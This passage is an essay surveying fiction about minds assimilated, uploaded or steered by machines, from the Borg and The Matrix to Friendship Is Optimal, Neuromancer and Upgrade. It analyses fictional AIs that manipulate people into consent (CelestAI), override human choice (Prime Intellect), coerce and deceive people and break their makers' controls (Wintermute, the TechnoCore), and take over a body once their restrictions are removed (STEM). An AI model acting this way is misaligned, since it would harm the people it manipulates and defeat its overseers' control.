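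The drone, cut off from the others, finds the silence hard to bear. The engineer Geordi La Forge befriends him and names him Hugh. To test him, Picard poses as Locutus and orders him to help assimilate the crew. Hugh refuses and begins to say "I" instead of "we". Picard drops the plan, and Hugh chooses to go back so that the Borg will not hunt his friends. In a later story, "Descent", his individuality has spread to other drones. They do not know what to do with it and fall under the control of Lore, Data's malicious brother, who promises them a purpose.

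### Adding a Queen

Until 1996 the Borg had no visible leader. They spoke in chorus, and nobody on screen could argue or bargain with them. That year, the film *First Contact* introduced the Borg Queen. The film's writers, Brannon Braga and Ronald D. Moore, said they first tried a script with only drones and found that the main characters needed somebody to talk to. *The Computers of Star Trek* argues that viewers could follow a villain more easily than a mind whose decisions came from all its members.

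In the film the Queen calls herself both "I" and "we" and says that she is the Collective, so she could be the collective speaking through one person. But *Star Trek: Voyager*, the series that used her next, shows her giving the Borg orders and once overriding them. There she is a ruler with subjects, and the Borg are much more like the people of Landru's planet.

The Borg Queen also introduced persuasion. Earlier Borg announced what they were going to do and did it. The Queen grafts human skin onto Data and tries to win him over with sensation. She tells Picard that making him another drone was never enough for her, because she wanted a willing partner. The film also gives Starfleet a single Borg to target, which it had lacked before. When the Queen dies, the drones aboard the *Enterprise* die with her, which makes the Borg defeat look more like the end of *The War Machines*.

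Assimilation became quicker too. Drones in the film inject microscopic machines called nanoprobes through tubes that shoot from their hands. The victim's skin turns grey within moments, and the surgery comes later. On screen this looks more like a vampire's bite than an operation. According to Memory Alpha, the Borg do not reproduce, and they add to their numbers only by assimilation. That rule comes from a *Voyager* episode and is hard to reconcile with the nursery in "Q Who" unless the babies were also captives.

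### Who comes back

Picard recovers physically within days but remembers everything. In the next episode, "Family", he breaks down and tells his brother that he tried to stop the Borg from using him and was not strong enough. Nobody in the story accuses him. Unlike Dodo, who had nothing to regret after WOTAN controlled her, Picard watched himself help kill thousands of people. By *First Contact* he wants revenge badly enough to risk his ship.

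Picard is also less hopeful about other victims than his own recovery would justify. In the film he tells his crew to shoot any colleague the Borg have assimilated, because they will be doing that person a favour, and he shoots an assimilated ensign himself. The script partly excuses this, since the crew are in a battle and have no time for surgery, but a captain still has a better chance of being rescued than an ensign.

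Seven of Nine, who joined *Voyager* in 1997, takes much longer. The Borg assimilated her as a small child named Annika Hansen, so she has little earlier self to restore. Captain Janeway cuts her off from the collective and has most of her implants removed, though her body now depends on some of them. Seven demands to go back. Janeway refuses, arguing that a drone cannot make a free choice. Seven replies that Janeway is deciding for her just as the Borg did.

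This is a good argument, and the series never fully answers it. Nobody aboard *Voyager* knew Annika, so nobody there can say what she would have wanted. Janeway has to guess what Seven will want once she is free. Seven does eventually come to value her independence, but a successful conversion by the Borg would also have left her content. The difference between what Janeway did and what the Borg did must therefore lie elsewhere, perhaps in Seven's ability to object once she is free.

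The 2006 Cybermen have it worst. For them, coming back means regaining enough feeling to understand that they have no body to return to.

### What critics think assimilation stands for

The medical reading of the Cybermen is the closest to Pedler's own idea of them. *Doctor Who villains echo concerns about technology* (2013) describes an essay in which Chris Willmott, a bioethics researcher at Leicester, and Bonnie Green treat the Cybermen as an expression of public concern about medical technology. They connect the Cybermen to spare-part surgery and to later debates about human enhancement. On this view, the fear is of losing the self gradually, through treatments that each seem sensible.

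Geraghty finds several other fears in the Cybermen, including totalitarianism and American economic power. He argues that they became more totalitarian in the 1980s, when their main aim was to absorb humanity. He bases the economic reading largely on Tobias Vaughn, the businessman in *The Invasion*, who praises uniformity and duplication as the basis of his empire. Geraghty also cites Alan Barnes, who suggested that *The Tenth Planet* might pit soulless communists against trigger-happy Americans. If so, the serial portrays both sides unfavorably, because the American general at the base nearly fires a doomsday bomb against orders.

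More broadly, Geraghty complains that critics have treated the cyborg as an American film character. Some trace the Borg to cyberpunk, the 1980s fiction of hackers, implants and powerful corporations, and to William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984) in particular. But cyberpunk can't account for the Cybermen, the silver-suited monsters that appeared on British television eighteen years earlier. A Cyberman told people in the 1960s that resistance was useless, and Geraghty thinks that line is the origin of the Borg's "resistance is futile."

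In *Why the Cybermen stomp*, Cranny-Francis focuses on consumer technology in the 2006 version. She takes the street scene to mean that the devices are programming the people. David Tennant, who played the Doctor, said much the same in a BBC documentary, saying that we already download information to our phones and that downloading it to our heads is a short step away. Russell T. Davies, the producer, spoke of a relentless drive to upgrade. This reading is unusually well supported because the people who made the episodes offered it themselves.

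Cranny-Francis also discusses Mr Crane, Lumic's deputy, who has "The Lion Sleeps Tonight" turned up in the factory so that he cannot hear the screams. She reads this as an example of how people avoid moral decisions by filling their attention with something pleasant. Crane numbs himself by choice, much as surgery numbs the Cybermen. But in the second episode he pulls off his earpieces, attacks Lumic's life support and dies for it.

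Quite a few stories give people reasons to join, though all these readings assume that joining is bad. Krail's offer of life without disease already had some appeal. Geraghty finds that newer *Doctor Who* stories, including audio dramas from the company Big Finish, present becoming a Cyberman as an attractive alternative to the limits of an organic body. In *Spare Parts* (2002), set on Mondas before the Cybermen exist, only implants keep a freezing population alive. Geraghty takes this as a sign that British audiences had come to accept technology in their lives and looked forward to more of it. Scripts are weak evidence of what viewers feel, but they show that writers no longer thought horror was the only possible response. In *Mediating Human-Technology Relationships*, Cranny-Francis describes the cyborg as a figure for both desires and fears about technology entering the human.

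*Star Trek* eventually arrived at the same idea. In the second season of *Picard* (2022), a scientist named Agnes Jurati merges with a Borg Queen and persuades her to build a collective whose members choose to join. They still have the implants and the link. If that collective is acceptable, then the old Borg were frightening mainly because they abducted people and gave them no way to leave.

### *Pluribus*, a collective with no computer

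In Vince Gilligan's television series *Pluribus*, which began in November 2025, scientists make a virus from a genetic sequence that arrives by radio from space. The virus joins almost everyone on Earth into one mind, without implants or a central machine. Carol Sturka, a novelist in Albuquerque, is one of about a dozen people who are immune.

Unlike the Borg, the joined people are gentle, apologetic and anxious to please Carol. Each of them knows everything the others know. When she sarcastically asks for a hand grenade, they bring her a real one, and they admit they would give her an atomic bomb if she insisted. They also intend to make her one of them as soon as they learn how, because they are sure she will be happier. Hundreds of millions of people died when the virus took hold, including Carol's partner. Yet a girl in Peru who is also immune chooses to join to be with her family.

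Many reviewers took the show to be about AI. They had in mind chatbots, which also draw on what huge numbers of people have written and cheerfully answer any request. Gilligan has said in interviews that he wasn't thinking of AI, because he had the idea years before ChatGPT was released, but he doesn't tell viewers they are wrong to see AI in the show. His open hostility to generative AI and the closing credits, which state that humans made the show, probably encouraged that reading.

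The plot has nothing like a computer in it, so the comparison rests on how the joined people behave. A viewer in 1966 would more likely have thought of communism or a religious cult. By 2025, an endlessly patient voice that knew everything and wanted to help reminded people of software.

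## How do stories shut human minds inside a computer?

The joined people in *Pluribus* still walk around Albuquerque. In most stories that shut minds inside a computer, people also lose the outside world, whether or not they keep their bodies. In a few stranger stories, people carry on with their lives while a network uses their brains for its own computing.

The idea is older than electronic computers. In Laurence Manning's *The Man Who Awoke* stories of 1933, people ask to have a machine replace all their senses with electrical impulses so they can live a life they choose. *Doctor Who* had a computer-generated reality called the Matrix in 1976, twenty-three years before the film *The Matrix*. Unlike Manning's characters, almost nobody in the film chose to enter the simulation, and most people have never lived outside it.

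### Bodies in pods

Lana and Lilly Wachowski's *The Matrix* (1999) follows Neo, a programmer who believes he is living in 1999. Morpheus, the captain of a rebel ship, tells him the year is closer to 2199. In Scraps from the Loft's transcript, *The Matrix (1999)*, Morpheus explains that people fought a war against the AI they had created and blackened the sky to cut off its solar power. The machines won, and they now grow human beings in fields of pods, run on their heat and electricity, and feed the liquefied dead to the living. Cables connect the captives' brains to the same simulation of late twentieth-century life.

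Using people as a power supply, as the machines do in The Matrix, makes no sense, because all of a body's heat comes from food and the machines would do better to burn the food. Morpheus says that a body produces over 25,000 BTUs of heat but doesn't say over what period. A resting adult gives off roughly 8,000 a day. Screen Rant calls the power supply idea a flaw and reports that the Wachowskis said in a DVD commentary that they "originally had a different idea." Neil Gaiman's "Goliath", a short story set in the same world, suggests that the machines use people as computer processors. According to Game Rant, nobody has definitively explained the change. Game Rant doubts a rumour that the studio thought audiences would find processors too confusing, and prefers the theory that Morpheus is wrong, since no living person saw the war.

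The change also weakens the reason for having a simulation. Using people as processors would require working minds, but a machine that wanted only heat could keep them unconscious. The film partly answers this when Morpheus tells Neo that the body cannot live without the mind. The machines seem to have learned this by trial and error. Agent Smith, a program that looks like a government agent, tells Morpheus that the first Matrix was a perfect world without suffering, but people would not accept it and "entire crops were lost." Some of the machines blamed their own programming, but Smith thinks that human beings define reality through misery and kept trying to wake from the dream. The machines then rebuilt the Matrix as an ordinary city, with office jobs and taxes.

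In *The Matrix Reloaded* (2003), the Architect, the program that designed the Matrix, says that nearly 99 per cent of people accepted it once they had a choice, even if they were barely conscious of choosing. Those who refuse end up in Zion, the rebels' underground city, which the machines have already destroyed several times and allowed to grow again. Rebels such as Morpheus unknowingly help to keep the simulation stable, because Zion takes in the people most likely to disrupt it.

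The agents police the simulation day to day and can alter it. The rebels take a moment of déjà vu as a sign that the agents have just changed something. Agents can also take over anyone still connected, turning that person's simulated body into their own with no call, persuasion or surgery. If somebody shoots the agent, the host dies and the agent moves to another body. Morpheus therefore tells Neo to regard the people they hope to save as enemies, and adds that many of them would fight to protect the system. Neo and Trinity later shoot their way through a lobby full of guards, who are presumably prisoners like everyone else, and the scene contains no sign of regret.

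Even so, Cypher, one of the rebels, wants to go back. He has spent nine years on a cold ship eating what he calls goop, and he offers to betray Morpheus if the machines will return his body to a pod. Over dinner, he tells Smith he knows that his steak does not exist and has decided that "ignorance is bliss." He asks to be rich and important, perhaps an actor, and to remember nothing. When Trinity protests that Morpheus set them free, Cypher answers that all he does is follow Morpheus's orders.

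The philosopher Robert Nozick had described a similar choice in 1974, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. He imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked, and thought most would refuse to plug in, because they want to do things and not just feel as if they had done them. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the question by asking students to imagine they were already in such a machine. When he told them their real life was in a maximum-security prison, 87 per cent chose to stay connected. About half did so even when he told them they were really a millionaire artist in Monaco. Some of the reluctance Nozick expected may therefore be a preference for whatever life a person already has. Cypher differs from the people in both thought experiments because he has tried both lives, and he prefers the false one. But he insists on forgetting the real one, so he must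 think that knowing the truth would spoil the illusion.

Cypher's strongest complaint is that he would have refused the red pill if Morpheus had told him the truth. The film makes Cypher easy to dismiss, because he murders several of his crewmates while he argues, but Morpheus's treatment of Neo supports the complaint. Morpheus offers Neo the pill and "the truth, nothing more," but says that nobody can be told what the Matrix is, so Neo agrees before he knows what he is agreeing to. The crew also has a rule against freeing people past a certain age, because their minds have trouble letting go, and Morpheus apologises to Neo for breaking it. Like Janeway with Seven of Nine, he has to decide for someone who cannot yet judge.

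### Brains on loan

In Dan Simmons's four Hyperion novels (1989–1997), a civilisation of AIs called the TechnoCore maintains the farcasters, portals through which people step from one planet to another. The farcasters connect most of the worlds in the Hegemony, the human government, which can now hardly do without the Core's advice. The captured people in these novels are not in pods and do not live in a false world.

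In *The Fall of Hyperion* (1990), the human characters learn that the Core lives inside the farcaster network and has been using the brains of the network's users as hardware without their noticing. These people are enclosed only in a loose sense, since they can go wherever they like, but their brains are working parts of a computer whose purposes they don't know.

The Core wants the computing power for a project to build an Ultimate Intelligence. Shmoop's study guide *The TechnoCore* explains that the Core can already predict 98.9995 per cent of human events up to 200 years ahead and cannot accept missing the rest. Its AIs disagree about people. The Stables faction is well disposed towards them, the Volatiles are not, and the Ultimates care only about the project. Kirk destroyed Landru's computer by arguing with it, but nobody could do the same to the Core because it has no single mind to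 convince.

Meina Gladstone, who leads the Hegemony, orders the destruction of the whole farcaster network. This ends the Core's use of human brains, at least for a time, but it also cuts off worlds that have depended on one another for centuries. Riots follow, and Gladstone lets the rioters kill her. Blowing up WOTAN did London almost no harm, because London did not yet depend on it.

The last two novels take place almost three centuries later, when the Core has found a new way to reach people. It secretly supplies the Catholic Church with cruciforms, parasites that attach to the body and bring the bearer back after death. Most people accept one gladly. In *The Rise of Endymion* (1997), the narrator discovers that the Core murders people when it needs more neural processing power. A young teacher named Aenea offers people a communion that leaves them unable to carry a cruciform. Many take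 it, accepting that they will die.

Simmons acknowledged a debt to Kevin Kelly's *Out of Control* (1994), a book about machines and economies that organise themselves. The Wachowskis had Keanu Reeves and Carrie-Anne Moss read the same book before showing them the script of *The Matrix*. Kelly's book may be one reason the later Hyperion novels and the film portray machine society similarly. But Simmons had published the idea of using brains as hardware four years before the book came out, so he can't have got that idea from it.

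### Through the laser and the Wi-Fi

*Tron* (1982) moves a whole person into a computer. Kevin Flynn, a games programmer, breaks into the system of his former employer, ENCOM, to prove that an executive stole his work. The Master Control Program, which runs the system, defends itself by turning an experimental laser on him. The laser sends Flynn into a glowing landscape inside the computer, where programs look like the people who wrote them. The Master Control Program makes the programs fight in games to the death and absorbs any that might be useful.

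The Master Control Program began as a chess program and now plans to break into the Pentagon and the Kremlin. This is an early story about an AI that gains power by taking over other software, but Flynn is the only human it captures. It rules the programs more as Landru rules his subjects. It punishes them for believing in "users", the humans outside, much as a government might suppress a religion. Flynn helps a security program named Tron destroy it, and the laser then returns him to his chair unharmed.

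In Steven Moffat's *Doctor Who* episode "The Bells of Saint John", broadcast on 30 March 2013, a company based in the Shard, a London skyscraper, uses the world's Wi-Fi to upload people's minds to a data cloud. Anyone with an internet connection can be taken. The company collects the minds with mobile robots that can look like anyone, except that the back of the head is a hollow dish. One robot takes the form of a little girl to reach Clara Oswald, a young woman who has just asked for help getting online. The Doctor reverses her upload, but a second robot, disguised as him, then uploads her completely.

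The manager, Miss Kizlet, has a human staff collect the minds and feeds them to a client, a bodiless alien called the Great Intelligence. She also controls people who are still in their bodies. In a café, she speaks to the Doctor through one customer after another, and at the office she uses a tablet to turn her employees' obedience up or down. The computers, like Tobias Vaughn's electronics in *The Invasion*, have no aims of their own.

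Miss Kizlet refuses to release anyone, so the Doctor sends a reprogrammed robot to upload her as well. Trapped in the cloud, she orders her staff to let her out, which they can do only by releasing everybody. Clara wakes up, but the dialogue makes clear that most of the others will die when released because their bodies are already dead. The Doctor calls that better than a living hell and goes ahead. The ending is darker than the cheerful last scenes suggest, and the episode spends hardly any time on the deaths.

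The Great Intelligence then orders the staff to erase their own memories. Miss Kizlet, a woman in her sixties, ends up sitting on the floor, asking in a child's voice where her parents are. She may have served the Intelligence since childhood, so she was probably the earliest victim of the scheme she ran.

Moffat said it was "time to get kids frightened of Wi-Fi," but denied that he meant to warn anyone about technology. He wanted an adventure in which aliens invaded in a new way, through something viewers had at home. Pedler and Davis had done much the same with the telephone. In the UK, 8.44 million people watched the episode, more than had seen *The War Machines*.

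### Safe from everything

In two stories published online, the computer that holds people inside it means them no harm and treats them well. Roger Williams wrote *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* in 1994 and posted it online in 2002. The story's supercomputer, Prime Intellect, must obey Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. The first law forbids a robot to injure a human or, through inaction, to let one come to harm.

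Prime Intellect discovers that a quirk in the physics of its own processors lets it alter matter at any distance. Every death is now a harm it could prevent, so the First Law requires it to act. It starts by curing the sick, but soon replaces the physical universe with a more efficient version that it can store and manage. It keeps everyone there forever and gives them whatever they ask for except death.

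In *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, the computer neither deceives people nor hates them. Its maker, Lawrence, never intended what it did, and nobody asked the rest of humanity. Caroline, who was 106 and dying of cancer when Prime Intellect restored her to youth, has come to loathe living this way. She spends the centuries playing games that end in her own violent death, and each time the computer brings her back. Eventually she and Lawrence bring Prime Intellect down and wake on an empty Earth, where they can grow old.

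Many readers will find it hard to side with Caroline completely, since she has apparently given up immortality on behalf of billions of people who were not consulted either. Williams makes the loss of danger and consequence her main grievance. Smith said something similar about the first Matrix, though people there rejected the perfect world without knowing it was false, while Caroline knows where she is.

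### How an AI talks everyone into uploading

*Friendship Is Optimal* (2012) is *My Little Pony* fan fiction by a writer who uses the name Iceman. Its AI absorbs humanity without hypnosis, and it is not allowed to force anyone to do anything. Each step follows from the goal that the AI's maker assigned.

Hanna runs a games studio and knows how to build a general AI. She fears that someone else will soon build a much more dangerous one, so she wants hers to come first. The toy company Hasbro has hired her to make an online *My Little Pony* game. She gives the AI that runs it, Princess Celestia (CelestAI to fans), the goal of satisfying human values "through friendship and ponies." She also prevents CelestAI from uploading people or altering their minds without their consent.

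CelestAI begins by running the game well. To satisfy players' values, it has to learn them, so it studies how each player plays and talks. It designs a cheap tablet for the game, which brings in more players and more information. Many of the friends players make in the game are characters CelestAI has created to suit them. David, a lonely and curious player, gets puzzles of the right difficulty and a companion who enjoys his company.

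At this point CelestAI has only partial control over how well players' lives go. They get ill, lose their jobs, quarrel with their families and eventually die, and it can do nothing about that through a tablet. Inside a simulation it could arrange everything and keep them alive for an enormously long time. Nobody told CelestAI to want uploads. It wants them because its goal is to satisfy people's values, which it does badly for anyone outside the computer.

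So it invents a way to upload people, which destroys the brain, and seeks their consent. It already knows what each player wants to hear. It can offer health to a sick person, and company or interesting work to others, and it can have a friend make the offer. It persuades governments to permit the procedure, which it calls emigration. People who hesitate can keep playing until they change their minds.

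Every person who leaves makes it harder for the others to stay. Shops close, services fail, and more and more of the remaining people's friends and relatives are inside the game. CelestAI does not have to threaten anyone, because staying has become miserable. Hanna emigrates too. When no people are left outside, CelestAI takes the Earth apart to make more computing hardware and spreads through space. It treats alien creatures that do not meet its definition of "human" as raw material, because their values do not count toward its goal.

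CelestAI obeys Hanna's safeguard to the end. The safeguard requires it to get a "yes" but doesn't limit how. CelestAI knows each person better than their friends do, and has as long as it needs. If someone refuses, it can ask again later with a better argument, when their conditions are worse, and it needs only one "yes" because consent can't be withdrawn. People mean what they say when they consent, but it is harder to decide whether they consent freely, since CelestAI has helped shape most of the circumstances in which they do so.

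The uploaded characters mostly enjoy themselves, and the story has no twist in which they turn out to be in torment. David goes on studying, makes friends and falls in love. Readers have disagreed over whether Iceman wrote a horror story or a description of heaven with an odd theme, and fans have set many stories of their own in the same world. CelestAI has to ask before uploading people, whereas Prime Intellect acts first and explains later, but the result is almost the same for anyone who wants to remain on Earth.

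### "Plaything" and the song of the Throng

In the *Black Mirror* episode "Plaything", written by Charlie Brooker and released on Netflix in April 2025, software moves into people's heads, so the episode belongs as much with assimilation as with enclosure. In 2034, police arrest a shabby man named Cameron Walker for shoplifting and find that his DNA links him to a murder in the 1990s. He willingly tells them the story.

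In 1994 Cameron was a shy reviewer for a computer games magazine. A programmer, Colin Ritman, showed him *Thronglets*, a game with no objectives, containing small yellow creatures that Ritman considered alive. Cameron stole a copy. After taking LSD, he came to believe he understood the creatures' chirping and began to look after them. When an acquaintance tortured some of them for fun, Cameron killed him. Over the next forty years he bought the creatures better hardware and fitted a socket to his skull so that they could join their minds to his.

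The arrest is part of the plan. Cameron asks for a pen and paper, draws a complicated symbol and holds it up to the camera in the interview room. The camera is linked to the state's central computer, and the symbol is code that lets the creatures in. They send a sound through every phone and loudspeaker, and everyone who hears it falls down. Cameron has said that the creatures will merge with human minds and end conflict. He smiles and holds out a hand to the detective who hit him during the interview, and the episode ends before anybody gets up.

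The signal works like WOTAN's telephone call, with two differences. Viewers can sympathise with the creatures' motive, having seen people torture them. Cameron also joined them by choice, long before the signal went out, though everyone else is given no choice. The only evidence that the merger is benevolent comes from Cameron, a lonely man who has had the creatures in his head for years and has killed for them, so his happiness, like Polly's and Sulu's, proves very little.

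### Is the upload the same person?

The prisoners in *The Matrix* keep their own brains, so there is no doubt about who they are. A story that moves a mind into a computer has to suppose that the person who arrives is the one who left. *Tron* avoids this problem by having the laser's inventors explain that it takes an object apart and holds its molecules in the beam until the computer puts them back, which they demonstrate on an orange. On that account, Flynn returns as the same matter in the same arrangement. "The Bells of Saint John" treats the mind more like a soul, a single thing that can leave a body and return to it. CelestAI's machines read the structure of a brain, destroy the brain and run a program with the same memories and character.

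Those who think the program is the same person usually rely on psychological continuity, an idea that goes back to the seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke. They argue that people remain themselves even as much of the matter in their bodies is replaced over a lifetime, because their memories, intentions and character continue. They conclude that a person also survives in a computer if these continue there.

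The main objection is that a program can be copied. Suppose CelestAI's scanner no longer damaged the brain. David would get up from the chair and go home, while a pony with all his memories woke up in the game. They could not both be David, since they would be two individuals living different lives from then on, and the man in the chair has the better claim to be him. If the pony is only a copy when David survives, it is hard to see how killing David could turn it into him. In the *Black Mirror* episode "USS Callister" (2017), a programmer makes conscious digital copies of his colleagues and bullies them inside a game, while the originals come to work as usual.

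Derek Parfit discussed such a case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A machine on Earth scans and destroys a traveller, and another on Mars builds an exact replica. Later, a new scanner leaves the traveller alive for a few days, long enough to talk to the replica. Parfit concluded that the replica may not be the same person, but that people are wrong to worry about this. In his view, what matters in survival is that someone continues one's mental life, and a replica does that about as well as ordinary survival. Other philosophers hold that a person is a living organism, in which case everyone who emigrates to CelestAI's game dies in the chair.

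A compromise is to replace the brain gradually. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec imagined a robot surgeon that replaces a conscious patient's brain with a simulation a little at a time, so that the patient never seems to stop existing. The philosopher of mind David Chalmers has argued that gradual replacement is the most promising way to survive an upload. Sceptics reply that replacing the brain slowly doesn't change the outcome. A prior question is whether a computer simulation of a brain would have any experiences at all.

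If uploads are the same people, CelestAI has used dubious pressure to move humanity to a new home, but if they aren't, it has killed everybody and kept a record of what they were like. The uploads' testimony could not settle the matter, because a perfect copy of David would remember agreeing to emigrate and would sincerely report that he had arrived safely. CelestAI has little reason to investigate, since its goal refers to human values and its definition of "human" includes the ponies.

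The philosopher Stephen Cave discusses these stories in "AI: Artificial Immortality and Narratives of Mind-Uploading", his chapter in the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *AI Narratives*. He treats uploading as a new version of a very old hope. In his earlier book *Immortality* (2012), he compared it to religious resurrection and argued that both run into the problem of copies, since a god who could rebuild a dead person from a perfect record could also build two.

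In the chapter, Cave discusses non-fiction by enthusiasts such as Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who present uploading as a coming technology and a way to escape death. He contrasts it with fiction that takes the difficulties more seriously, and sorts these difficulties into problems of identity, stability and substrate. The problem of identity is whether the copy is the same person as the original. The problem of stability is whether a human personality could last without its old body and with no natural end. Caroline's centuries of staged deaths are a good example. The problem of substrate is that a digital mind still depends on physical equipment, which can fail and which somebody has to run.

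The problem of substrate is the part of Cave's argument most relevant to mind capture. An uploaded mind depends completely on whoever operates the computer, even if it is free of the body's weaknesses, as enthusiasts say. Miss Kizlet's victims cannot leave unless her staff press the right key. CelestAI gives David everything he wants, but he would have no way to object if its goal required something else. Cave's chapter is about immortality rather than takeover, and his point holds without a hostile machine, because the operator's bankruptcy or a power cut would also endanger an upload.

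## How do stories let a machine steer people in everyday life?

In stories about steering, people stay in their own bodies and often in their old jobs. Many never find out that a machine is directing them, whereas people who emigrate to CelestAI's game know that they have gone somewhere. The machine can steer people without hypnotising them if it controls what they know and what they stand to lose.

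### Wintermute's crew

In William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* (1984), an AI called Wintermute wants to merge with another AI, Neuromancer, but can't do it alone. The Tessier-Ashpools, a rich family who live in orbit, built the two AIs. In *Cyberpunk Culture and Psychology* (2021), the literary scholar Anna McFarlane writes that the family meant to keep them apart so that their combined power would not threaten humanity. A police force named after the mathematician Alan Turing arrests people who help an AI outgrow its limits. The merger also requires somebody to say a password at a terminal in the family's villa, and Wintermute's makers designed it so that it could not know the password. Wintermute wants to merge because the woman who conceived the two AIs gave it a compulsion to do so.

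Wintermute starts with Colonel Willis Corto, who is in no condition to refuse. He is the only survivor of a raid on a Soviet computer centre, and he had a breakdown after learning that his own government had expected the raid to fail. In a Paris hospital, doctors try to treat his schizophrenia by having him program a small computer. Wintermute apparently reaches him through it and builds a new personality, Armitage, on top of the old one. Armitage is calm, efficient and well funded, and he believes he is a former officer running an operation.

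Armitage hires a bodyguard named Molly and sends her to fetch a hacker named Case. Case once stole from his employers, who damaged his nervous system with a poison so that he could no longer enter cyberspace. In the novel, cyberspace is the shared landscape through which hackers reach other computers. Armitage pays a clinic to repair the damage. Afterwards, Case learns that sacs of the same poison are slowly dissolving in his arteries, and that Armitage will have them made harmless only when the job is finished.

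The others have their own reasons. The recorded mind of Case's dead teacher, the Dixie Flatline, will help if Case promises to erase him. Peter Riviera, a sadist who can make people see illusions, must charm 3Jane, the only Tessier-Ashpool awake in the villa. The Rastafarians of Zion, a settlement in orbit, lend a ship because their elders have heard a voice on the radio that may be a prophet's, though they admit the prophet may be false.

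*William Gibson* (Brians, 2016), a chapter-by-chapter study guide to the novel, makes it easy to see how slowly the crew learns what is going on. Case hears the name Wintermute in the fourth of twenty-four chapters. By the seventh, he and Molly have worked out who probably rebuilt Armitage. But Case learns what his mission really is only in the thirteenth, from the Turing police who have come to arrest him. Wintermute kills the officers with a gardening robot and a light aircraft, and Case goes back to work. He has been fairly sure for six chapters that an AI employs him, but knowing this hardly changes what he does, because the poison is still in his blood.

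Wintermute also tries the telephone. As Case walks through a hotel in Istanbul, a payphone rings, and a synthetic voice gives its name and says it is time to talk. He hangs up. Every other phone in the row then rings once as he passes. WOTAN would have captured him with the first call, but Wintermute's call has no power over the listener and it has to find another way to get his attention. Later it talks to him inside simulations made from his own memories, using the faces of people he knows. It tells him that it improvises more than it plans. (So did Gibson, who wrote without an outline and didn't know how the book would end.)

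McFarlane describes Wintermute's power as the only thing holding Armitage's mind together, and that hold fails late in the job. He becomes Corto again, believes he is still in a raid that ended years ago, and tries to escape to Finland in a lifeboat. Wintermute, which no longer needs him, jams the hatch open, and he dies in space.

Neuromancer steers people differently. It traps Case on a simulated beach with a copy of Linda Lee, his murdered girlfriend, and invites him to stay, which is the kind of enclosure Cypher wanted. Case refuses and helps get the password out of 3Jane. After the two AIs merge, Case asks the new AI whether it runs the world now, and it tells him that things are no different. It has found signs of another AI near Alpha Centauri and seems much more interested in that. Critical Posthumanism, a website about how technology has changed ideas of the human, complains that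 Gibson can take a conscious machine seriously only by letting it leave. Still, few stories of this kind have an AI that breaks every human control on it and shows no wish to govern.

### Parts that don't know the plan

McFarlane writes about such plots more generally in "AI and Cyberpunk Networks", her chapter in the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *AI Narratives*. She thinks cyberpunk is no longer just a genre but also a way to show what algorithms and data do to people's lives, and that it describes technology as it already is instead of predicting what it will be. She says it shows that we are cyborgs now, "components in a system that we cannot completely understand."

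McFarlane's reading, in which people are parts of a system that nobody fully understands, fits Wintermute's crew very well. Each member knows one task, like the workers in Forster's Machine, and is paid or frightened into doing it. Other critics have compared Case with a contract worker, who sees only as much of the business as his contract requires. But McFarlane's reading fits Wintermute itself less well. Such a system needs no one at its centre, and Gibson put Wintermute there. Corto in particular is the victim of a deliberate scheme, and calling him a component of a network understates Wintermute's responsibility.

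An idea in McFarlane's thesis, *A gestalt approach to the science fiction novels of William Gibson*, fits Corto better. She argues that in *Neuromancer* and its two sequels, life and consciousness are defined by autopoiesis, a biological term for a system continually producing and maintaining itself. By that test Wintermute is alive, since it arranges its own next stage, while Armitage is hardly a person, because something else has to maintain him.

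### A hacked memory

Bruce Sterling, the editor of the cyberpunk anthology *Mirrorshades* (1986), named "body invasion" as one of the movement's themes and "mind-invasion" as an even more powerful one. Mamoru Oshii's animated film *Ghost in the Shell* (1995) features both heavily. It is set in 2029, when people commonly have computers connected to their brains and a good hacker can break into someone's "ghost", the film's word for the mind.

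A garbage collector tells his workmate that his wife wants a divorce and he can't see his daughter. A friendly man in a bar has given him a program to get into his wife's mind and read her thoughts, and he runs it from public terminals along his route. The program is really part of an attack on the foreign minister's interpreter. When the police catch him, they tell him that he has no wife or daughter and has lived alone for years. The photograph he thinks is of his little girl actually shows him and a dog. He asks whether they can remove the false memories, and they offer him little hope.

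The man from the bar fights the police like a trained agent, but after they catch him he can't remember his mother or say who he is. Both men were unknowingly working for someone called the Puppet Master.

Armitage has a false personality, whereas the garbage collector seems to have kept his own. He is still an ordinary, rather talkative man, and he acts as such a man might if his marriage were ending. The Puppet Master steers him by making him believe he has a family to lose, so it doesn't need to control his will.

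The Puppet Master, whom the police take for a human hacker, is a program that a branch of the Japanese government wrote for espionage. It became aware of itself while moving through the world's networks, and it asks for political asylum as a living being. It can copy itself, but it doesn't count copies as offspring, since a virus that killed one could kill them all. It wants variety and the ability to die, so it asks Major Motoko Kusanagi, a police officer whose body is almost entirely artificial, to merge with it.

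Kusanagi asks for a guarantee that she will still be herself after the merger, and the Puppet Master says there isn't one. They merge as government snipers destroy both their bodies. In a new body, she tells her colleague that she is neither the woman he knew nor the Puppet Master. How freely she agreed is debatable, but the Puppet Master at least explained itself to her. It gave the garbage collector false memories of a daughter without telling him, and he learned from the police that she didn't exist.

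### A chip that asks permission

Leigh Whannell's *Upgrade* (2018) has a much smaller cast. Grey Trace repairs old cars by hand and distrusts computers. His wife's self-driving car crashes in a bad part of town, and a gang murders her and leaves him paralysed from the neck down. Eron Keen, a young inventor, offers to implant a chip named STEM that will carry signals between Grey's brain and limbs. The chip lets Grey walk again, on condition that he tells nobody about it.

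Then STEM starts speaking to Grey in a polite voice that only he can hear. It spots a clue in police footage that leads to one of the killers. Grey goes to the man's house, gets into a fight and is losing badly when STEM offers to take over, but it says it needs his permission. He agrees, and his arms and legs fight with inhuman precision while his face shows horror. The fight ends when STEM uses Grey's hand to kill the man with a kitchen knife.

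The next time, Grey knows what he is agreeing to. He wants information from another member of the gang, so he lets STEM torture the man while he looks away, much as Mr Crane had the music turned up in the Cybus factory. Keen then tries to switch the chip off remotely, which would paralyse Grey, so Grey finds a hacker to remove the chip's restrictions. After that, STEM can move his body without his permission.

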